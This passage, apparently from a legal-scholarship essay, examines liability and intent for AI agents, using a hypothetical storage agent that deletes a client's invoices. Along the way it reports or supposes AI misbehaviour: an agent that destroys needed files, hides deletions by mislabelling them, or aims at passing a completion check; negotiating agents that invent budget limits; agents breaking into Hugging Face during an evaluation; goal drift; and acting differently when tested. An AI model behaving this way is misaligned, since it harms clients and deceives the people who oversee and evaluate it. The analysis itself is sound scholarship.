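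|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05% | $1,800 | No |
| 0.83% | 0.083% | about $3,000 | Borderline |
| 2% | 0.2% | $7,200 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.5% | $18,000 | Yes |

The true chance could be less than half the estimate, and omitting the step would still be negligent. If the true chance is higher, the case for the step is stronger. Hidden goals mostly make the estimate too low, since an agent that behaves well in tests may behave worse elsewhere.

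A firm also doesn't need to know the agent's goal to ask for a list or keep a backup. Herbosch recommends keeping a person involved where errors could do serious economic, moral or medical harm. He also considers an explainable system inherently more reasonable to use, because the same amount of supervision prevents more harm. A firm that cannot estimate the risk can still limit it in these ways, and a court can blame the firm for failing to do so.

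This reply is weaker if the agent might work around the precaution, for example by describing the invoices as temporary files in the list it shows the employee. The 0.2% would then also be a guess and would depend on the agent's goals.

Developers can estimate the odds of a loss better than any one customer can. If 10,000 firms use the same agent and each faces a 2% yearly chance of a $400,000 loss, together they will have about 200 losses a year, totaling $80 million. One firm might wait decades to learn whether the 2% was right, but a developer that collects reports could find out within months. The estimate will be least reliable when an agent is new or has just been updated.

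The objection shows that an agent's goal is evidence about the probability of harm, not that a claimant must prove a motive. If a developer's tests revealed that the agent was trying to lower a storage figure, the developer would have reason to expect it to delete needed files when a disk held nothing else to delete. Releasing the agent without a safeguard would then be more clearly negligent than if the tests had shown nothing. The goal matters here as a source of danger that somebody should have found, like a worn brake in a car that later crashed.

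### Design defect, vicarious liability and strict liability

In a design-defect claim, the client would sue the developer over the product itself. Ayres and Balkin consider this the best analogy for a badly designed or trained program. The usual American test weighs risk against usefulness. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unsafe. The client would have to prove that the agent is a product, that the developer sold it, and that a defect in the unaltered agent caused the loss. The client could easily describe an alternative design in which the same agent cannot delete anything permanently until a user approves. The comparison of costs and benefits resembles the one in negligence, except that one change by the developer could protect every customer.

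Whether software counts as a product is less certain. Lawyers have traditionally thought of products as physical objects, and courts have sometimes treated programs that supply information as services. Herbosch expects courts to accept AI agents as products.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* supports that expectation. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. She alleged that the app's design was dangerous for children, partly because it lacked proper age checks. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. Garcia did not have to show that a chatbot wanted to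 harm her son. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Herbosch also argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, which could matter for systems that learn the wrong goal. American law distinguishes a bad design from a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, as when one bottle in a batch has a crack. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. On this view, the training levels that always put the coin in the same place might be a manufacturing defect, and the developer of a commercial system with a similar flaw could not escape liability by showing that it took care.

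Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. For example, an employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer was not careless. The claimant must prove the employee's wrong, the employment relationship, and the wrong's connection with the work. A program cannot take the employee's place in this rule, because it has no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong. Huberman compares harm that cannot be traced to any careless person with harm from a natural event, since the victim has nobody to sue in either case.

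He proposes to treat autonomous machines as a new legal category of agents that are not legal persons, and to make their deployers liable for wrongful harm the machines cause in the course of deployment. Since tort law judges outward conduct and not inner character, as Huberman notes, a court could compare the deletion with what a careful clerk would have done. A clerk who erased the only copies of a client's invoices to make room would be careless, so the firm would pay. It would pay even if it had locked the folder, tested the agent and kept backups, the case where the responsibility gap looked most real. However, the proposal is not current law, and it puts the cost on the deployer, who usually knows much less about the agent than its developer does.

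Under strict liability, a claimant must prove that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The common law reserves this rule for a few activities, such as keeping wild animals or using explosives. Huberman argues that autonomous machines do not belong on the list, because some of them, such as self-driving cars, should be safer than the people they replace. For products, defenders of the rule say producers can spread the cost among customers or insure against it.

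In the invoice example, the firm takes the same precautions under strict liability as under negligence. Even if it had to pay for every loss, it would buy the confirmation step, because $3,000 is less than $7,200, but not the $1,000 safeguard against the last $800 of risk. The difference is that the firm bears the remaining losses under strict liability, while the client bears them under negligence. Strict liability also largely avoids the dispute over odds, because the firm makes its own estimate and pays if it is wrong, so no court has to decide whether the chance was 2%.

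### Blaming the chatbot in court

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. But Air Canada's policy required passengers to apply before the flight, and the airline refused to pay. According to a BBC report, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

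The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot, and the tribunal did not need to find out what the chatbot was trying to achieve. Herbosch cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* to show that a company with a chatbot has a duty to avoid negligent misrepresentation, which is giving someone false information through lack of reasonable care.

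California's legislators wanted to rule out Air Canada's argument before anyone tried it there. Their bill, AB 316, became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused" the alleged harm. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the Moffatt case as an attempt at this defence and acknowledged that no defendant had ever succeeded with it.

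Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other parties. The committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could present relevant evidence in response.

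Senators nevertheless amended the bill on 2 September 2025. The amendment clarified the bill's effect on other defences and evidence, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The enacted section preserves any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, as well as evidence that someone else was partly at fault. These provisions cover all three of the groups' concerns, although both groups were still listed as opponents that day.

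*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, a press release from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes the bill's author calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The bill is simple, but it is less clear that it is powerful. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make it any easier for claimants to prove a case. If the storage agent had deleted invoices in California, the firm could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the deletion. A defendant can therefore still use Matthias's claim that nobody can predict a learning machine, but has to support it with evidence about the particular harm, which would be difficult for a firm whose agent had permission to delete a client's files.

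### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union has gone further by making it easier to sue software makers. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or first used commercially after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product. The explanatory recitals, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), confirm that this includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet.

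Liability under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does not depend on fault. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product's safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The makers of Matthias's lift could not escape liability merely because they did not foresee its behaviour.

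The directive also deals with the problem of proof that Bathaee raised. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Under the recitals, this can include documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. Courts can require the evidence to be presented clearly and must protect trade secrets.

A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the law requires an activity log, a missing log counts as a breach. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

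The presumption most relevant to unreadable systems applies when proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty and state that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but a developer may have to explain its own system to do so, and therefore bears some of the consequences of not understanding it.

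However, the client with the missing invoices would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also used them privately. If the same agent had deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, but it would generally have no material loss to claim if it could restore them from a backup for free.

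Manufacturers also keep a defence that resembles the responsibility gap. They are not liable if they prove that nobody, not just they themselves, could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Finland's draft law does so, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's survey *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (June 2026). Finland and Sweden also planned to drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof, which would make the presumption easier to use.

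A claimant generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until a member state has put it into national law, and many states were late. In June, Faegre Drinker reported that only Hungary had finished and that 13 other countries, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

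A separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to the invoice client. It covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A European business that loses its records must therefore rely on its contract or on ordinary national law, without the proposed presumptions.

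The withdrawal remains controversial. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI. The Product Liability Directive may not cover harm at that stage, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

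Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and gives an injured person no claim for compensation.

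## The view that intent can be inferred from behaviour

Ayres and Balkin assume that AI programs have no intentions and want the law to do without intent, which some other legal scholars think concedes too much. Jurors can't see into a defendant's mind either, so they infer the defendant's intent from what the defendant did. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can treat an AI agent's conduct in a similar way, provided that the consequences fall on people.

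The philosophical background is Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. One is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. Another is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works inside. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Someone playing a chess computer cannot trace its circuits but can safely expect it to defend its queen.

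Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, because there is nothing more to having them. Gervais and Nay need only the weaker claim that talking about goals has become the practical way to describe systems that adapt over long tasks.

### What courts already infer

Contract law relies most heavily on outward behaviour. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The Virginia court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously.

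Criminal law treats conduct as evidence of a state of mind, but the defendant must actually have had that state of mind. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court accepted that jurors ordinarily infer intent from the circumstances. Morissette had taken old bomb casings from an air force practice range and said he thought they were abandoned. But the Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had treated the taking itself as proof of intent. A defendant can therefore answer an inference from conduct with an explanation. The storage agent can also give one, but nobody knows whether to believe it.

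Companies have no minds, yet the Supreme Court accepted in 1909 that they can commit crimes that require intent. Courts usually attribute an employee's state of mind to the employer, but they went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, even if no single employee had put the facts together. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that "corporations compartmentalize knowledge".

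*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites this case for the idea that a court can combine the knowledge and purposes of many employees into one corporate mind, but the passage it quotes covers only knowledge. It makes some sense to say that an employer knows three facts when three clerks each know one of them, but combining the clerks' purposes does not produce a wish to break the law if none of them has that wish. Corporate intent also consists of mental states that real people had, whereas nobody knows whether the parts of a neural network have anything comparable. The case shows that American courts will construct a state of mind when they have a reason to, but it provides no method for constructing one from a program.

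### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay accept that intent, as they describe it, is a construction. They regard it as a tool the law uses to separate binding promises from casual talk, grade blame, and trigger stricter duties. A court should therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular rule. The answer could be yes for a tort claim and no for a criminal charge.

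They propose five factors. The right-hand column below applies them to the storage agent.

| Factor | What favours treating conduct as intentional | The storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chose means that nobody specified | Strong: nobody told it which files to delete |
| Goal persistence | It adapted to obstacles and kept going | Unknown: nothing stood in its way |
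| Inducement of reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Weak: the client never dealt with it |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Strong |
| Deployment context | It worked in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | Fairly weak: these were ordinary business records |

Only two of the factors, autonomy and persistence, concern what the agent was doing. Opacity is an odd factor, because not knowing a system's purpose becomes a reason to treat the system as purposeful. Opacity makes more sense as a rule about proof. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts might draw adverse inferences against a company that controls a system and cannot explain it, which is reasonable, but a court could do that without calling anything intentional. They also do not weight the factors, so two judges could agree on every factor and still reach opposite results.

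Gervais and Nay would hold people and companies responsible, not the AI agent, whatever a court decides about intent. They reject legal personhood for AI, partly because nobody can meaningfully punish a program and partly because its makers could use its legal status to avoid liability. They rely on the law of agency, under which a principal who gives an agent wide discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. An employee who tells an AI agent to "free up storage" gives it very wide discretion, so the firm would be responsible for the agent's choice of files.

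In criminal law, they refuse to attribute a guilty mind to the system. They look instead for recklessness in the person who deployed it, much as the judges in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case about automated trades, looked to what a programmer had known. They add that a deployer who declines to test an opaque system under stress may be wilfully blind. That goes a little far, because someone who never ran a test may not have thought about the danger, and so may lack the awareness that the Model Penal Code requires for knowledge.

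### Fifty servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that courts associate with intent. In one, an agent had to build a working server with a login system while the test environment introduced failures. Required software was missing, the agent lacked permission to change files, another program occupied its network port, or its settings became corrupted partway through. The order and severity of these failures varied at random over fifty trials.

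The agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely repeated a command that had failed, and usually tried another approach. It completed the task more often when all four kinds of failure were present than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs were hopeless, so the agent abandoned its tools and started again, sometimes in another programming language. In several trials classified as giving up, it had written complete code but the environment blocked it from running.

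In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. The buyer was instructed to minimise cost, keep flexibility and obtain the source code. The seller was instructed to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted exchanges, and the agents added terms that nobody had suggested. They also misled each other by opening with inflated demands and inventing budget limits and cost constraints.

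The server experiment is weak evidence of intent, because the goal was in the prompt. An agent that sticks to "build a server" might want a server, want to satisfy whoever asked for one, or want to pass a test at the end. Any of these motives would produce zero switches. The failures made the task harder without giving the agent anything else to pursue. Zero switches in fifty trials is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, since an agent that switched that often would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of never switching in those trials.

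In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents one goal, such as minimising emissions, and then exposed them to a competing one, such as profit. Every agent drifted from its original goal under adversarial pressure, and drifted further after spending longer pursuing the competing goal as a means to its own. Stating the original goal forcefully reduced the drift considerably. The persistence that Gervais and Nay found may therefore be due as much to their clear prompt and the absence of competing pressure as to the agent itself.

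The negotiations are more informative because nobody asked the agents to invent budget limits. The model may have picked up this tactic from human writing about bargaining, and calling the invented limits lies requires a further claim about what the agents believed. But a firm that lets such an agent negotiate can now expect this behaviour, which is what matters for recklessness. The perfect rate of agreement is also suspicious, because a buyer who wants low cost and flexibility should sometimes walk away. If these agents never do, they may be pursuing agreement itself, a goal that was in neither set of instructions.

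Gervais and Nay don't name the model or report how often the agents finished the server or misled each other. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that one AI agent helped to judge whether another had kept to its goal.

### Evidence about the people behind the system

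Mukherjee and Chang want to use a system's characteristics as evidence about the people who made and used it. They describe their approach as a "permeable" legal fiction, in contrast to corporate personhood, which can shield the people behind a company. A court would examine three features of the system, each a proxy for an element of human fault:

- **Goal-directedness** stands in for intent. The evidence includes the reward function, which scores the system during training, and the examples used to adjust it.
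- **Predictive processing** stands in for foresight. The evidence includes risk scores and warnings that the system generated before it acted.
- **Safety architecture** stands in for the standard of care, and covers the safeguards that the designers built or left out.

The court would then place these findings in a causal graph of the people, organisations and AI systems involved, and use it to divide culpability. For the deleted invoices, the developer's training, the firm's grant of permission and the employee's instruction would each have an arrow leading to the agent. Further arrows would lead from the agent to the deletion and the client's loss. If the log contained a warning that some files might be client records, the court could attach the warning to the agent in the graph and ask who had set up the work so that nobody would read it.

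The graph is useful because it extends the analysis beyond the agent. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a market report. That system then launches others, which copy protected material on a large scale. None of the systems can be a defendant, and the user never mentioned copying.

The proxy for intent is more useful for judging developers than systems. A reward function that favoured evading copyright protection would be excellent evidence of what the developer wanted, but poor evidence of what the trained system was pursuing, because a system can learn a goal that nobody gave it, as the agent in the coin game did. In such a case, examining the reward function will reveal no wrongdoing by the developer and will not explain the harm. The proxy for foresight is too broad. Mukherjee and Chang would count the risks described in a model's training data towards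 what its developer should have known. A large language model has trained on text about almost every risk that people have written down, so this rule would make nearly everything foreseeable. Warnings in the log are much better evidence because they relate to the particular act.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a score for use before anything goes wrong. Evaluators rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting on its own initiative), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan over time) and coherence, and take the average:

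score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A system that scores at least 3.0 is at level 3, and one that scores at least 3.6 is at level 4, the highest. They give a score of roughly 3.0 to their example, a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer. They recommend that the lawyer approve important clauses and that the system have limited freedom to change them. Because memory, planning and access to tools all affect the score, they argue that developers can choose how intentional a system's behaviour will be.

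Chiappetta and Mahari describe the score as an unvalidated proposal. The average can also hide a lack of foresight, which matters in law. A system that scored 4 on everything except foresight, and 0 on that, would average 3.2, reach level 3 and look highly intentional without anticipating any consequence of its actions, including harm. The separate ratings avoid this problem and would be more useful to a court. But they measure how strongly a system pursues goals, so two storage agents with quite different goals could receive identical ratings.

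### A formula for intention

Computer scientists have tried to define what it is to intend a particular outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start with a woman who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them, so growth is what she intends. In simplified form, an agent that did *a* intended the outcomes *Y* if there was an alternative *a′* such that

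EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with Y guaranteed)

EU is expected utility, the average value of the results by the agent's own standards. "Guaranteed" means that *Y* turns out as it would have under *a*. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the inequality, which keeps irrelevant side effects out of *Y*.

Suppose the storage agent values having 50 GB free at 10, loses 1 for each command it issues, and gives no weight to the client's records. It can delete the invoices with one command.

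- Value of deleting the invoices: 10 − 1 = 9
- Value of doing nothing: 0

| Outcome guaranteed in advance | Value of doing nothing | At least 9? | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB is free | 10 | Yes | Yes, as its end |
| The invoice files are gone, which frees 50 GB | 10 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| The client loses its records, but no space is freed | 0 | No | No |

By this definition, the agent intended to delete the files but did not intend the client's loss. This matches the legal distinction between purpose and knowledge. Ward and colleagues explain that their definition covers only outcomes that an agent wants, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. If the agent had been practically certain that the client would lose its records, a lawyer could still say that the agent caused the loss knowingly.

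The inferred intent depends on which alternative the agent's action is compared with. Suppose the agent could also have freed 50 GB by deleting old installers, which takes two commands and is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Guaranteeing the space no longer makes the alternative as good as deleting the invoices, because deleting the installers frees the same space. Guaranteeing that the job takes one command does make it as good, since its value rises to 10 − 1 = 9. The agent therefore deleted the invoices to free space if the alternative was doing nothing, but to save a command if the alternative was deleting the installers, which is a much worse reason to the client.

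Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), whose work Ward and colleagues build on, met the same difficulty in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, with the example of a man choosing between jobs. He takes one that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results, but if it is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the analyst choose the comparison, and suggest including what society regards as the moral option. For the storage agent that would be the installers, but this is a judgement about how the agent should have behaved, which cannot be derived mathematically.

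The calculation also uses the agent's values, which nobody can read. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an evaluator guarantees an outcome, runs the system again and checks whether it changes course. The agent in the coin game did not change course even when a coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the system always chooses the best available action, whatever is changed, and changes course only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions at best approximately.

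In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) measure how close an agent came to making an event as likely as it could.

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_agent is the probability of the event given how the agent behaves, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any reasonable agent in its place could have produced. The scope of agency is P_max minus P_min. On a disk full of business records, even a careful agent that freed 50 GB might have a 90% chance of deleting the invoices, which would be P_min. If P_agent for the storage agent was 98% and P_max was 100%, its quotient would be 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8. That quotient is high, but the scope of agency was only 0.1, so the agent had little opportunity to do better.

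Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the measures on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. The collision alone gave a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, which was too low for a conclusion. They then varied the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. With 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, enough to count as evidence of intent under their thresholds. A second car scored only 0.14, and a third stayed near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, an inconclusive result. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), presents the same measures as a way to analyse harm after the event.

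A high quotient can still be misleading. A storage agent that always deletes the largest files first will score 1 if the invoices are always the largest, although by Ward and colleagues' definition it need not intend the client's loss. The quotient measures how reliably behaviour leads to an event, and an agent pursuing one goal may reliably cause side effects. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the agent believes and can offer only incomplete evidence of intent. They also need an accurate model of the environment, which is easier to build for a stretch of road than for a firm's computers.

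### One log, three goals

The main objection to inferring intent from behaviour is that one record of behaviour can fit several goals. Suppose the log shows that the storage agent listed the folders by size, deleted the largest, checked the free space and reported that it had finished. It may have been trying to get 50 GB free, to pass an automatic completion check that measured free space, or to follow the literal words "free up storage" regardless of why anyone wanted the space.

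Each explanation suggests that a different party may be responsible. If the agent's goal was to free space, the obvious candidate is the firm, which gave a disk-clearing tool access to a client's records. If its goal was to pass the check, the candidate is the developer, who may have trained it on tasks where only passing a check counted. If it was following its instructions literally, the employee should perhaps have said which files to keep. The factors in *The Phantom Agent* don't help to choose among them, because the agent was equally autonomous and equally opaque in all three cases.

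Courts also have to infer people's intent from their behaviour, but jurors can draw on their own experience as people. They know a good deal about why a clerk might delete files, which lets them rule out most of the strange explanations. They have no such experience of trained neural networks, though an AI system's training history can partly substitute for it. Investigators can also restore the disk, change one condition and run the agent again, which no court can do with a clerk.

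Two changes would be enough to separate the three goals:

| Changed condition | Goal: 50 GB free | Goal: pass the check | Goal: obey the literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check reads a status file that the agent can edit | Deletes files | Edits the status file | Deletes files |
| A bigger drive provides the space in advance, and the check already shows a pass | Stops | Stops | Deletes files anyway |

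An agent that deletes files in the first test and stops in the second was probably trying to free up space. These tests are versions of Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, since each one supplies an outcome in advance or offers an easier way to get it. A further test could examine what the agent recognised. If it spares a folder labelled "client invoices, only copy" but deletes the same folder when it is named "archive_2019", the problem may be something it failed to notice, whatever its goal.

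Such tests need many runs. If the agent deletes the invoices in one run out of thirty, investigators who restart it thirty times have a 36% chance of never seeing the deletion, and they would need about ninety runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Investigators also need the same version of the model and all the input it had at the time. If the developer has withdrawn that version, or the firm did not keep the files, no test can recreate the conditions.

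With a language model, changing the conditions can also change the goal. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations: the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, telling the storage agent that there is already plenty of space might prompt it to consider for the first time whether deletion is wise.

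No test of behaviour will work if the agent recognises the test and acts differently, or if two goals lead to the same actions in every condition investigators can create. Dennett might reply that two goals which never lead to different behaviour are one goal. But investigators can try only some conditions, and the goals may lead to different actions in one they never thought of. Evidence from inside the model might help distinguish the goals, if researchers could obtain and interpret it.

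Even a clear result shows only a tendency. If the agent edits the status file in 95 runs out of 100, its developer released a system that tends to aim at passing the check, and a court can ask whether the developer should have found that out. The result does not prove that the agent was aiming at the check on the day it deleted the invoices, because that run might have been an exception.

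## The view that firms must keep records and give reasons

All the tests that could separate the storage agent's possible goals need materials that only companies hold, such as the log and the version of the model that ran. One response is to require companies to keep these materials and to explain what their systems did. On this view, a company that profits from a system nobody can read must still be able to account for what the system did. If it can't, it should not use the system for decisions that matter.

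The argument is about accountability more than blame. The firm, not the client, chose an agent whose workings it could not inspect, so the firm should bear the consequences of not knowing. But keeping records is different from giving reasons. A record can show that a certain model, given a certain input, issued a delete command at 14:02, but even a complete record of a neural network's activity, however large, could fail to explain why.

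### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defended a strict version of this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She calls a model interpretable if people can follow it directly. The usual alternative is a black box with a second, simpler model attached to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation can't be entirely faithful, because if it matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in nine cases out of ten, a person who has been denied a loan can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case.

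Many engineers accept this because they expect black boxes to be more accurate. Rudin argues that they generally are not when the data consist of meaningful facts such as ages, debts and past convictions. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 130 factors and that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm she helped develop used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce a rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can check how it treats them and can object to it, for example because it uses sex.

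Rudin argues that when records are limited and noisy, many models usually have nearly the same accuracy, and at least one of them is probably simple. Her argument is about typical data, so it doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists in every case. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova and colleagues, including Rudin, later gave it some support by arguing that noisier data lead to larger sets of good models. Lending and criminal justice both involve a lot of noise. For example, much of what determines whether someone repays a loan happens after the lender has decided.

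Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems hard to oppose, since it would replace an argument about what is generally true with a measurement.

The philosopher Alex John London disagreed in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that in medicine, proven reliability often matters more than an explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He is right that an explanation can't replace testing. But the results of a clinical trial apply to patients like those in the trial, and the agent in the coin game passed every test until someone moved the coin. Knowing how a system works is one way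 to guess when its test results will no longer hold.

Readable models can also make mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in. Readability may therefore help an investigator who has a week to study a model more than a clerk who has to handle many cases quickly.

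Rudin's argument also applies better to lenders than to the invoice firm, because no one-sentence rule can read an instruction in English and tidy a disk. But the firm could have a neural network propose deletions and a short conventional program block any that affected a client's folder. The program's list of protected folders would be a labelled internal state like those in the old planner. The list wouldn't explain why the network had proposed deleting the invoices, but the program would have blocked the deletion.

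### Logs, instructions and oversight in the AI Act

European lawmakers asked for less than Rudin did. The EU's AI Act allows black boxes even for important decisions, but it sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor its operation. Developers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Those people must be able to understand its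 limits, resist trusting it too much, override it and stop it.

Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A lender could comply with much of this without understanding its model. It could tell an applicant that a score counted for most of the decision and that the score drew on income, debts and payment history. This would describe the procedure around the network but not what happened inside it. The period for keeping logs is also short, so a person who finds an error at the end of the tax year might learn that the lender had lawfully deleted the log in the summer.

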